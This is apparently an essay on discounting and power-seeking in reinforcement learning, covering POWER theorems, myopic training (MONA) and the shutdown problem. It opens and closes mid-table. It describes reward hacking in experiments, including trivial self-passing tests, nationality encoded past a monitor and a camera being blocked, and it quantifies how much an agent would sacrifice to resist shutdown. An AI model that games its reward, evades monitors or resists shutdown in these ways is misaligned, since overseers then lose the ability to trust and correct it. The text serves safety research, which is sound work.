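|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.745 | 0.5005 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.941 | 0.671 | 0.500 |
| 0.99 | 0.985 | 0.943 | 0.679 |
| 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.943 |
| Limit as γ → 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

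With ten transit states and a choice between one ending and 99, an agent at γ = 0.5 should continue toward the 99 endings for just over half of reward functions (50.048%). Even infinitely many endings would raise this only to 50.049%. At γ = 0.99, the same agent should continue for about 94% of reward functions.

The advantage reaches half its full size when γ^k = 1/2, where k is the number of transit states. This happens at γ ≈ 0.933 for k = 10 and at γ ≈ 0.9993 for k = 1,000. The horizon 1/(1 − γ) must therefore be roughly 1.4 times the number of transit states. How patient an agent must be before it tends to keep its options open depends on how far away those options are, so a horizon of 100 steps is long when they are ten steps away but short when they are a thousand steps away.

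The limit of 0.99 agrees with a general result in the 2020 paper. If all the paths worth considering end in states where the agent can stay, then as γ approaches 1, an optimal agent becomes equally likely to end up in each of those states. Here there are 100 such states, and the agent reaches 99 of them by continuing.

#### How much depends on the reward distribution

For k = 1 and n = 2 the formula gives (3 + γ)/6. Turner and colleagues report the same probability for a small environment with one path on one side and two on the other. They used this environment to show why Theorem 14 needs a continuous distribution. If a fair coin toss sets each state's reward to 0 or 1, the two paths that continue have a combined probability of 14/24 (about 58%) once ties are shared out. This probability is the same at every γ strictly between 0 and 1 because, however impatient the agent is, the next two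 rewards are equal half the time, and then later rewards decide. Theorem 14 rules out such a constant tendency for continuous rewards.

The uniform distribution also hides an effect of averaging. With a single ending on each side (n = 1), the formula gives 1/2 at every γ, although the optimal action for an individual reward function can still change with γ. If each state's reward is instead the larger of two uniform draws, high rewards are more common, and with one transit state, continuing is optimal with probability 1/2 − γ(1 − γ)/9, or about 47% at γ = 1/2. Stopping has a slight advantage when most rewards are above average, because it gives a single reward while continuing gives a weighted average of two. Turner and colleagues similarly found, to their surprise, that a tendency can exist in an environment for some reward distributions and not for others.

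### Delay and POWER

The same factor appears in POWER. If a state allows only one move, the agent cannot influence the next state's reward. The state's POWER is then 1 − γ times the expected value of that reward, plus γ times the next state's POWER.

 Repeating this for a chain of ℓ forced moves gives Proposition 4 of the 2020 paper:

POWER(start of chain) = (1 − γ^ℓ) × average reward + γ^ℓ × POWER(end of chain)

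Delay therefore lowers POWER towards the average reward, which is what an agent gets if it has no choices. In the example with ten transit states and 99 endings, the stopping state has a POWER of 1/2 at every γ. The first transit state has nine forced moves ahead, so its POWER is 0.5 + 0.49 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.69, at γ = 0.9 and about 0.501 at γ = 0.5.

Because of this, the POWER ranking of two states can reverse as γ changes. As we saw earlier, a choice among three states where the agent can stay forever gives more POWER than a choice between two that comes one step sooner only when γ is above 2/3. Even a choice among 99 such states gives less POWER than an immediate choice between two if it comes after ten forced moves and γ is below about 0.898.

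POWER can also fall as γ rises. Turner and colleagues give the example of a state where the agent can either stay or step to a neighbouring state, from which it must return immediately. With uniform rewards, the first state's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 at γ = 0 to 7/12 at γ = 1. A near-myopic agent gets the better of two next rewards, but a patient one cannot stay in the neighbouring state. POWER cannot fall as γ rises if the agent is able to stay in every state, because a more patient agent could then follow a less patient one's route and pause at random along it, giving each state the same share of the total weight as it had for the less patient agent.

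At γ = 1, a state has at least as much POWER as any state it can reach (Theorem 17), because every lasting outcome available from the second state is also available from the first. A fully patient agent in a deterministic environment can therefore keep or lose POWER by moving, but never gain it. With discounting, the agent can gain POWER by getting closer to its options. In the example at γ = 0.9, POWER rises from 0.69 in the first transit state to 0.99 in the last. Gathering resources raises POWER in this formal sense because it shortens the delay before the agent can use them.

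### Very patient agents and average reward

When rewards are drawn from a continuous distribution, average reward is often a reasonable approximation to γ = 0.999. But the orbit theorems are claims about every orbit, and for such claims the approximation can fail at every γ below 1.

In the same environment, with k and n both at least 2, suppose every state has a reward of 1 except one, which has a reward of 0. The orbit has one member for each state that could have the 0.

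| Where the 0 is | Relabellings | Best action for any γ strictly between 0 and 1 | Best action under average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping state | 1 | Continue | Continue |
| A transit state | k | Stop | Tie |
| One of the n endings | n | Tie | Tie |
| Starting state | 1 | Tie | Tie |

If the 0 is in a transit state, the agent loses one reward by continuing and never recovers it, since no ending gives more than 1. So stopping is strictly better under k relabellings and continuing is better under one, however close γ is to 1. Under average reward, the single lost reward has no weight, so the two actions tie under the k relabellings and continuing is still better under the other one. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe this difference between average optimality and Blackwell optimality. In the k tied cases, both actions are average-optimal, but only stopping is Blackwell-optimal.

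The preference for stopping is slight. With ten transit states and γ = 0.99, stopping is worth 100 from the next step onwards, and continuing is worth between 99 and about 99.1. But the definition of "most reward functions" counts every strict preference, however slight.

Proposition 6.9, the result about actions that holds at every discount factor, doesn't apply here because its copying hypothesis fails. Stopping puts all the weight after the start on one state, whereas every way of continuing spreads it over the transit states and an ending, so no relabelling of the states turns stopping into a way of continuing. The proposition's other conditions are met, since the agent cannot return to its starting state and no third action leads to either side. Theorem 6.13 does apply, but only to average reward, because it compares only where the agent spends its time in the long run.

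#### Breaking the ties

If all the rewards in an orbit differ, no two endings tie, and the problem disappears once γ is high enough. For each relabelling, the optimal choice stops changing at some γ below 1. There are finitely many relabellings, so above some γ continuing is optimal for exactly n/(n + 1) of them. That γ can be very high, though. For example, an environment with ten transit states and two endings has 14 states, including the starting and stopping states. Suppose the rewards are 0 and the thirteen whole numbers from 9,988 to 10,000. At γ = 0.99, stopping is strictly better whenever the 0 falls on a transit state, which happens in 10/14, or 71%, of relabellings. Continuing reaches its final share of two-thirds only when γ passes roughly 0.9999.

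*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) surveys and improves the known upper bounds on such thresholds. Its results are for two-player games, which include a single agent's decision problem as a special case. An upper bound exists only if the rewards and transition probabilities are restricted, for example to whole-number rewards and probabilities with a common denominator. In a deterministic environment with N states and rewards of at most W in absolute value, an older result guarantees that every optimal policy is also average-optimal if the horizon 1/(1 − γ) is above 8WN³. This bound is about 220 million for the 14-state example, where a horizon of roughly 10,000 is enough, so the guarantee can be very loose.

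Blackwell optimality can require much more patience. Even in deterministic environments, the horizon needed can grow faster than any power of the number of states, and in stochastic environments it can grow as fast as 2^(N/3). The extra patience is needed to distinguish policies with similar returns, including those that tie on average reward. As patience increases, an agent's choice of where to end up may therefore stop changing long before its choice of route does.

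#### What continuity adds

For a given distribution over reward functions, if one action leads to strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it also does so at discount factors close enough to 1, because POWER is continuous in γ. How close depends on the distribution, and the result does not give a single γ that works for all distributions.

Continuity also doesn't guarantee that ties at γ = 1 persist at lower γ. In the orbit with a single 0, if the 0 is in any transit state after the first, stopping and continuing both lead to a POWER of 1 at γ = 1. At any lower γ, stopping leads to more POWER, because the agent that continues still has the 0 ahead of it. This happens in k − 1 relabellings, while continuing leads to more POWER in only one. With three or more transit states, the comparison of POWER therefore favours stopping at every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

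A result about POWER also doesn't settle which action is optimal. For independent rewards from a continuous distribution, the 2020 paper proves separately that each path's probability of being optimal is continuous in γ, which is why the probability in the transit example rises smoothly to 0.99. For general distributions, the later version of the paper leaves the connection between average reward and γ near 1 to future work. It only conjectures that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

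### POWER in a maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, computed how POWER varies with the discount factor in small grid worlds. Their main environment is a maze of 31 cells on a 7 × 7 grid, with rewards attached to positions. For a single agent with γ = 0.01, POWER was highest at the local junctions. The theory predicts this, because at γ = 0 a state's POWER is the average of the highest reward among its next states. If the agent can also stay put, this average is 2/3 in a dead end, 3/4 in a corridor and 4/5 at a three-way junction. For far-sighted agents, the high values moved to cells near the centre of the maze, which are fairly close to every other cell.

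POWER has been described as more concentrated for far-sighted agents. That description refers to which cells rank highest, and the differences between cells are small. Since the agent can undo every move, neighbouring cells differ in POWER by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of every cell approaches 31/32, because the agent can reach any cell and stay there.

#### Two agents with unrelated goals

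The results change when a second agent can interfere. Harris and simonsdsuo put two agents in the maze, H for a human and A for a powerful AI system. They sampled many reward functions for H and trained it to an optimal policy for each, as if it were alone in a fixed environment. They then froze those policies and trained A against them, assuming that an AI system learns so fast that the human's policy is effectively fixed. The two agents' rewards were statistically independent. They calculated each agent's POWER at each of the 31 × 31 = 961 joint positions, then measured the correlation between the two across positions.

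| | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents may not share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, so positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less, even though their goals were unrelated. But the correlation wasn't consistently stronger for far-sighted agents. When the agents could pass through each other, it was weaker for the far-sighted pair. Forbidding them from sharing a cell weakened the correlation for short-sighted agents and strengthened it for far-sighted ones.

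In two of the joint positions tested at γ = 0.1, H stands in the same cell, while A is either in the corridor cell next to H or further off at a junction, where A has more moves available. When the agents could share a cell, H's POWER was 0.680 with A in the corridor and 0.653 with A at the junction. When they couldn't, A's presence in the corridor blocked one of H's moves, and H's POWER was lower with A in the corridor (0.640) than at the junction (0.651). Being next to each other now lowered both agents' POWER, which gave them a shared reason to keep apart.

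At γ = 0.99, being able to block the other agent became an advantage. A had its highest POWER when H was in a dead-end corridor at the upper right and A was two steps away from sealing H in. H had unusually low POWER in the same positions. Harris and simonsdsuo were surprised that signs of this advantage appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, but they didn't publish the data from the intermediate discount factors.

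The transit formula suggests one possible reason. An advantage that takes k steps to arrive is multiplied by γ^k, which stays small over most of the range and then climbs steeply. For k = 10, it is about 0.001 at γ = 0.5, 0.35 at γ = 0.9, and 0.90 at γ = 0.99. Trapping H takes A a few steps at the start and benefits A for as long as H stays trapped, so we would expect a steep rise at high γ even without a sudden change in how the agent plans.

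## What a short horizon does and does not rule out

Lowering γ can shrink the majority in favour of keeping options open almost to nothing, but it doesn't make any behaviour impossible. Turner and colleagues prove this in an appendix (Proposition E.30). For any reward function over states and any two discount factors strictly between 0 and 1, some other reward function over states has exactly the same optimal policies at the second discount factor as the original has at the first.

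### Moving foresight from the discount factor into the reward

Let V(s) be the optimal value of state s under the original rewards and the original γ. To get the same behaviour at a new discount factor γ*, give each state the reward

R′(s) = V(s) − γ* max E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, E averages over chance, and the maximum is over the agent's actions.

The proof uses the Bellman equation, in which a state's optimal value equals its reward plus the discount factor times the best expected value of the next state. The construction defines R′ by subtracting that second term, calculated with γ*, from the old optimal value V, so V satisfies the Bellman equation for R′ at γ*. The equation has only one solution, so every state keeps its old optimal value. At either discount factor, an action is optimal if and only if it maximises E[V(s′)], because multiplying by γ or γ* doesn't change which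 action has the highest value. The optimal policies are therefore the same.

Suppose a start state leads either to a stop state with zero reward or, through one transit state, to a goal state with a reward of 1 per step forever.

| State | Original reward | Value at γ = 0.9 | New reward for γ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 − 0.1 × 9 = 7.2 |
| Transit | 0 | 9 | 9 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 |
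| Goal | 1 | 10 | 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 9 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At γ* = 0.1, the new rewards give each state the same value as before: 9/0.9 = 10 for the goal, 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 9 for the transit state and 7.2 + 0.1 × 9 = 8.1 for the start.

Continuing is optimal at γ = 0.1 even under the original rewards, because stopping is worth nothing. The construction matters more if the stop state gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Under the original rewards, a patient agent then values stopping at 5 and continuing at 9, so it continues. At γ = 0.1, stopping is worth 0.56 and continuing 0.11, so the agent stops. The construction raises the stop state's reward to 4.5 and leaves the other three new rewards unchanged. With these rewards, the near-myopic agent also values stopping at 5 and continuing at 9, so it continues. It doesn't have to look as far as the goal, because the transit state's reward of 8 already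 exceeds the value of stopping.

The construction also works in the other direction. It makes an agent with γ* = 0.9 stop where the near-myopic one would by giving the transit state a reward of about −0.89, which cancels most of the value of reaching the goal.

If a course of action is strictly best for some reward function over states at one discount factor between 0 and 1, it is strictly best for some reward function over states at every discount factor in that range. Shortening the horizon therefore doesn't change which courses of action can be strictly best. For example, no reward function over states makes moving back and forth between two states strictly best at γ = 0.9, and none does at γ = 0.1.

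The proposition doesn't show that a majority at one discount factor holds at another, because its construction changes the reward values instead of reassigning the same values to different states. The rewards 0, 0, 1 and 0.5 belong to a different orbit from 7.2, 8, 9 and 4.5. A lower γ can therefore remove most of the majority for continuing, as it did with ten transit states and 99 endings. Anything that is optimal for some reward function at γ = 0.99 is also optimal for some function at γ = 0.5, but such functions may be rare.

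The claim that near-myopic agents have little reason to preserve options holds for rewards drawn at random, when the options are several steps away. It can fail for designed rewards. Suppose a chess program maximizes only the reward for its next move, and that reward is a strong player's estimate of the program's chance of winning after the move. The program will give up its queen to force a mate ten moves later, even though its objective gives no weight to the mate itself.

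### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

To use the construction, someone has to know or estimate V. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed a training method in *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") that relies on an overseer for this estimate. Training reinforces each action only for its immediate reward, but that reward includes the overseer's judgement of how much the action improves future prospects. Because the reward depends on the action as well as the state, γ can be exactly 0 without making every policy equally good.

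Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the true optimal value of what comes next, the myopic learner learns an optimal policy for the original long-run task. If the approval instead reflects the value of continuing as some expert would, the learner does at least as well as the expert.

MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces a preparatory step when it leads to a later reward, whereas MONA reinforces it only if the overseer already thinks it is a good idea.

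Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments, giving both the same rewards.

- **Writing tests, then code.** The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a solution. It earned reward first for valid and correct tests, then for passing them. After about 500 training steps, ordinary training produced trivial tests. For a sorting problem, the model wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a "solution" that returned its input unchanged. The MONA-trained model earned less measured reward but did better on held-out tests, across ten runs of each method.
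- **Loan applications.** The same model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. In the synthetic data, the rewarded answer always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With +1 for a match and −1 otherwise, the best average score without using nationality was 0.4. Ordinary training exceeded that by hiding nationality in the tone of the summary, which a monitor failed to catch. MONA reached roughly 0.4, and changing the stated nationality didn't affect its decisions.
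- **Camera Dropbox.** On a 4 × 4 grid, an agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole, less 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera and score twice. An agent optimising one step ahead, with perfect approval, pushed in one box as intended. Blocking the camera became more common as the horizon grew.

The MONA paper also describes a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Ordinary training was expected to teach the agents to collude, and MONA to prevent it. The agents sometimes explored collusion but never settled on it, so the comparison was inconclusive.

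A further loan experiment fits Proposition E.30 closely. The researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from the summary, and used the resulting score as approval in place of an overseer's judgement. Training was still myopic, yet the summaries again began to convey nationality. The approval now contained an accurate estimate of the flawed long-run reward, so maximising it one step at a time produced the unwanted strategy again. At the extreme, an overseer could play out the whole episode and compute approval from the final reward, which would turn MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want approval to depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on what happened when the agent tried it.

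Producing such approval with limited resources remains a problem. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, started from the data released with the original study, where ordinary training ended with a reward-hacking rate of 91.5%. MONA ended with 0.0% hacking and the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with classifiers that learned to predict intended and hacked behaviour. The best run showed no hacking, but showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

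This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to cheat at it. The run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of Heath's settings had only one run. Longer training might bring back either competence or hacking.

Even perfect myopic optimisation doesn't strictly rule out long-range hacks. If the first step of a hack happens to give high immediate reward, a myopic agent takes it and can exploit the result later. A longer horizon also doesn't always bring more reward. In one small example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent looking one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, and an agent looking two steps ahead gets −91. Farquhar and colleagues consider accidental hacks much less dangerous than ones an agent has been optimised to find. That seems right, but it is a judgement about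 which environments are likely rather than a theorem.

A drawback of MONA is that it would probably miss surprising good strategies, such as AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, because a move earns no approval if no overseer can see its merit. The MONA paper didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025.

### How much fits into one step

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming environment, for example, the model could write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. The agent also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

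A short horizon does not rule out seeking power that increases reward immediately. An advantage k transit states away is discounted by γᵏ, which is always 1 when k is 0. Suppose an agent's reward is the balance of a bank account it controls, and one command would give it control of a thousand accounts. Even at γ = 0.01, it would issue the command, because the larger balance arrives in the next state. If gaining control took three steps that each gave slightly less reward than doing nothing, the same agent would usually do nothing.

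More capable agents can do more in one action. They might write and run a program where a weaker agent would have to click through a hundred screens. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step well below the size at which it could have an unacceptable effect on its own. They warn that this could be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman systems, and that nobody knows how severe.

Because γ applies per step, how quickly an agent discounts in real time depends on how long each step lasts. The 100-step horizon at γ = 0.99 is ten seconds for a game-playing agent that acts ten times a second and more than three months for an agent that acts once a day. If steps become m times as long, γ must be raised to the power m to keep the same rate of discounting. A factor of 0.99 per second becomes about 0.55 per minute and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ per hour. An agent that halves the weight of rewards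 with each day of delay has a γ of 0.5 if it acts daily and about 0.999992 if it acts every second.

Calling an agent "near-myopic" because of its γ alone can mislead, because a step can be any length of time. An agent that considers only the next step may be harmless if each step is one keystroke, but if each step is "run this company for a year", the agent has a long horizon in the ordinary sense, whatever its γ.

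A low γ also reduces the weight of rewards gradually with delay, so a large enough distant reward can always outweigh a small near one. At γ = 0.5, a reward 20 steps further off gets about a millionth of the weight, but an agent would still wait for it if it were two million times as large. MONA can instead use a hard cut-off, which counts the next few rewards at close to full weight and ignores the rest. With a cut-off of several steps, however, later rewards still have some indirect influence, because they shape how training adjusts the agent's later actions, which in turn affect the rewards inside the window.

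### The discount factor in training and the horizon of learned goals

Developers rarely discount rewards when training language models with reinforcement learning. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1 and that people seldom try other values. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) also sets γ = 1 and calls it common practice.

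Part of the reason is that each step is so short. These frameworks typically treat each token, a word or piece of a word, as one action, and the model often gets a single reward at the end, such as a score for a correct answer. With γ = 0.999 and a response of 10,000 tokens, the first token would get credit for less than 0.005% of that score. Discounting would also favour short answers. The survey suggests that this could be a useful way to limit length, but notes that few have explored it.

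Training can use γ = 1 because every episode ends, so the total reward stays finite. The horizon is still limited to the episode, since nothing afterward earns any reward. The objective also differs from average reward, under which the single final reward would count for nothing.

Agents that act in a simulated world often still use a discount. *GROW* (2026) trains agents that take in images and text, and applies γ to each interaction with the environment. The standard algorithm it uses for comparison has γ = 0.995, a horizon of 200 interactions. The choice of γ there balances giving credit to nearby actions against completing long tasks.

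Something other than the discount factor γ may limit the horizon. Heath's code for MONA sets γ to 1.0, which by itself would suggest a perfectly patient agent. The code makes training myopic by cutting each recorded episode into pieces of one or four steps and treating each piece as a complete episode.

These numbers describe how training assigns credit, not what the trained system cares about, if it cares about anything. Language models first learn by predicting one token at a time, yet, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, they produce coherent paragraphs. Similarly, an agent trained on immediate reward can learn a policy that works over many steps. If developers give a model a stable character, it might also pursue long-term aims that its reinforcement learning never rewarded.

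Suppose a company trains a financial adviser model on single replies, with experienced planners scoring each one. No reward carries over from one reply to the next. But the planners give high scores to advice that will pay off in thirty years, so the model has to learn to reason that far ahead. The goal it learns might be only to write replies that planners like, or it might be to make its clients rich in old age. Both goals would earn the same scores, so the training horizon doesn't determine which one the model learns. Only the second goal would give the model a reason to stay in operation after the conversation ends.

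The mismatch can also occur in the other direction. Training a model with γ = 1 on hour-long tasks gives it an incentive to plan across the whole hour, but does not directly train it to value what happens in the next hour.

Myopic training removes one source of long-range planning, because it does not reinforce early steps for their later rewards. To conclude that the resulting agent is short-sighted, we would need evidence about its behaviour, especially when a sacrifice now would bring a large gain later.

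### Patience and the price of avoiding shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley studied agents whose preferences are already fixed, however training produced them. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) is about the difficulty of designing agents that shut down when people press a button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Its Third Theorem connects this problem to patience. The theorem assumes that the agent achieves its goals to some measurable extent at each step, that its preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, and that it can compare any two options (Completeness).

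A patient agent will sometimes give up a little now for a large enough gain later. Such an agent may face two trajectories, one in which it carries on and one in which someone shuts it down partway through. If it prefers carrying on, or is indifferent, it must prefer carrying on with an improved future to being shut down, even if the improvement requires an earlier sacrifice. If it prefers being shut down, it will choose shutdown over carrying on with slightly more now and a worse future. In both cases the agent sacrifices something early to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed, and the more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice.

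Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers facts. He argues that, to be of much use, the agent should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. If it is also indifferent between shutting down immediately and shutting down after a step with no discoveries, it will give up 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown at the second and find 101 facts then.

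A discounting agent does this if γ is above 50/101, or about 0.495. At γ = 0.1, the agent would give up 50 facts only for more than 500 at the next step. A lower γ raises the return the agent requires, but for any γ above 0, some return is high enough.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) puts figures on a similar trade. An agent earns 1 per step and faces a probability p of shutdown at each step, unless it confronts the humans and removes the risk. The most it would pay to do so is

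C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

| γ | Shutdown risk per step | Highest cost worth paying, in steps of reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | −0.33 |

The negative figure means that the least patient agent wouldn't confront anyone even if there were no penalty for doing so. This result depends on the assumption that confrontation uses up the current step's reward, since the first term starts from the next step. If the agent could confront the humans and still collect that reward, all three figures would rise by 1, and the agent with γ = 0.5 would accept a penalty of up to 0.67.

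Thornley considers it promising to train impatient agents by giving less reward for later achievements, but more patient agents are both more useful and willing to sacrifice more to control the button. The approach works only if people can ensure that interfering with the button requires a greater sacrifice than the agent would make. He adds that an agent caring only about the next step would seem to be "flailing wildly", because a step is only as long as the gap between its actions. This argument is persuasive for a robot moving its joints, but less so for an agent that writes a long document as a single action, or for one that earns MONA's far-sighted approval at every step.

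Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies mainly to Thornley's First Theorem. Under that theorem, agents that prefer their shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to keep it unpressed. Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than not, but drops it when asked. An urgent request is also evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, so an agent that cares about the outcome may change its mind about which future is better. Such an agent could have more reason to shut down if it is patient, because it then gives more weight to a disaster that is still some way off.

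Thornley answers part of this. Developers could train an agent to be averse to tampering with the button, but he doubts that they could confirm the aversion was general and strong enough. A patient agent might spend resources finding a method that the training didn't cover, or decide that the benefits of tampering outweighed its aversion. Thorstad responds that this worry arises only if the agent is already disposed to cause a catastrophe after people have emphatically asked it to stop, and that this disposition needs a separate argument. They disagree more about how much a trained agent will care about what people want than about the theorems.

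Thornley's preferred solution is to drop Completeness. An agent could then have no preference between trajectories of different lengths while still preferring more success to less within each length. It could be arbitrarily patient without giving anything up to change when it shuts down. Thorstad describes recent experiments in which agents in small grid worlds learned roughly this behaviour. They collected coins efficiently however long the game lasted, and chose at random between making it shorter or longer.

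He objects that this wastes opportunities. If a short game offers one coin and a longer one offers 100, an agent that picks each length half the time collects 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. The loss grows without limit as the longer game offers more coins. The experimenters knew of this problem. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely an ordinary agent is to resist shutdown.

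*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to govern AI agents, discusses two other responses. Alessio Benavoli and colleagues propose lexicographic preferences, in which one consideration outranks any amount of another. If accepting shutdown ranks first, no later reward can outweigh it, however patient the agent is. *The Law of Stop* notes that the surrounding systems must still be able to handle the agent's sudden absence. Conitzer proposes building an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. Thornley's Third Theorem also covers that agent if it meets the theorem's other conditions, and implies that a more patient agent would give up more to get its shutdown button pressed.

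## Retargetable decision-makers and the choice of what to relabel

Most of the results so far concern agents that always make the best choice, which no real agent does. Turner and Tadepalli showed that the counting argument doesn't need this assumption. It works for any *retargetable* decision procedure, meaning one whose choice we can move from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one by relabelling its input. The result still depends on what we relabel. In one of their examples, the choice of what to relabel determines whether the agent usually survives or usually dies.

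### The definition and the theorem

Suppose a procedure takes an input θ, such as a list of values for the three endings of the Pac-Man game, and chooses an outcome from a set A or a set B, possibly at random. An input *favours* A if it makes the procedure more likely to choose from A than from B.

The procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if a single relabelling turns every input that favours A into one that favours B. For a maximiser in the Pac-Man game, swapping the values of death and the cherry does this. The procedure is *n-fold retargetable* if every orbit has n relabellings φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions:

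- Each φᵢ turns every input that favours A into one that favours B.
- The relabelled inputs are still among the inputs we allow.
- Two different relabellings never turn inputs that favour A into the same input, even if they start from different ones.

Theorem 3.6 concludes that in every orbit, at least n times as many inputs favour B as favour A.

To prove it, let S be the set of inputs in an orbit that favour A. Applying φ₁ to every member of S gives a set of the same size, because undoing φ₁ recovers the originals. The first two conditions ensure that every member of the new set is an allowed input that favours B. The same is true for φ₂ through φₙ, and the third condition ensures that the n sets don't overlap. Together they contain n times as many inputs as S, all favouring B.

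Turner and Tadepalli give an example that shows why the third condition matters. Suppose the ghost, cherry and apple receive the values 1, 2 and 3 in some order. A procedure chooses death for the orders 1-3-2, 2-1-3 and 3-2-1, and survival for the other three. Swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's always reverses the choice, and so does swapping it with the apple's. The orbit still splits evenly, because the two swaps can produce the same order. The first turns 1-3-2 into 3-1-2, and the second turns 2-1-3 into 3-1-2 as well. Inferring a two-to-one majority for survival from the two swaps would therefore count the same inputs twice.

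### Choosers that don't maximise

In the three-outcome game, a maximiser is twofold retargetable from death to the two fruits. A random chooser, which picks each outcome with probability 1/3, survives with probability 2/3 whatever its input. No input makes death more likely than survival, so the random chooser satisfies the definition trivially. A chooser that always picks death isn't retargetable, because no relabelling changes what it does.

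Turner and Tadepalli prove that several other rules are also retargetable. These include *Boltzmann-rational* choice, in which an option's probability rises exponentially with its value, and *satisficing*, which picks at random among all options above a threshold. The table shows how these rules behave across the six relabellings of the values 10, 5 and 0.

| Rule | Favour survival | Tie | Favour death |
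|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Lowest value | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Boltzmann-rational (temperature 1) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisficing (threshold 3) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Random ending | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always death | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The satisficer ties whenever death is worth 5 or 10, because death and one of the fruits are then both good enough. Turner and Tadepalli say survival has a strict two-thirds majority here too, but their figures show the four ties. Aiming for "good enough" therefore doesn't remove the tendency to survive.

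The input can also be a single number instead of a list of values. Another of the paper's decision-makers takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and picks death only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers changes the choice from death to survival, so the inputs that lead to survival outnumber those that lead to death five to one.

When a procedure's choice is probabilistic, we can't always chain these majorities together. A reader of the paper found an example with three options and three inputs:

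| Input | Chance of X | Chance of Y | Chance of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |

X is more likely than Y for two of the three inputs, Y is more likely than Z for two, and Z is more likely than X for two. So even if most inputs favour gaining resources over merely surviving, and most favour surviving over dying, it doesn't follow that most favour gaining resources over dying. The reader later noted that this problem doesn't arise when options are compared only by whether they are optimal.

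### When avoiding an action means dying

The things we relabel have the same role here as the reward domain had for optimal agents. For example, in the two-button game with utility over action histories, swapping the first presses moves a maximiser from A to B and from B to A. The theorem therefore applies in both directions, which gives the tie we found earlier.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the choice of what to relabel with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer collects treasure in a temple full of traps. The explorer starts on a platform above a ladder and has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump.

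Suppose a procedure picks the first action with the highest immediate reward, where reward is defined over state–action pairs. If down has reward 10 and the other four actions have rewards 8, 6, 4 and 2, the procedure picks down. Swapping the rewards of down and jump makes it pick jump instead, and we can redirect it to each of the other three actions in the same way. Each swap gives a different reward function, because a different action ends up with the highest reward. The procedure is therefore fourfold retargetable away from down: for each relabelling under which it picks down, there are at least four under which it picks another action. If all the rewards differ, it picks down under exactly a fifth of the relabellings.

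The agent doesn't need to know the rewards in advance. Suppose it learns them over T trials. In each trial, it takes the action that looks best, except that with probability ε it tries one of the other four. It finds the best action by the end with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)^T. With 100 trials, this is about 92% for ε = 0.1, which is enough to preserve the four-to-one majority when the rewards differ. For ε = 0.01, the guarantee falls to 22%, which is too low for the argument to work.

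The same calculation gives the same majority against each of the five actions, wherever they lead. Turner and Tadepalli then suppose that the agent will die unless its first action is down. If it uses the greedy procedure, it dies in four-fifths of relabellings when the rewards differ, even though survival is average-optimal for most reward functions over states.

To see how the reward domain and the horizon combine, suppose the four other actions lead straight to a single death state, while the ladder leads to nine rooms where the agent can settle. Once the agent is dead or has settled in a room, each of its five actions leaves it where it is. If rewards are independent and continuous, the probability that going down is optimal is as follows.

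| Reward defined over | Only the next reward counts | Only the long run counts |
|---|---|---|
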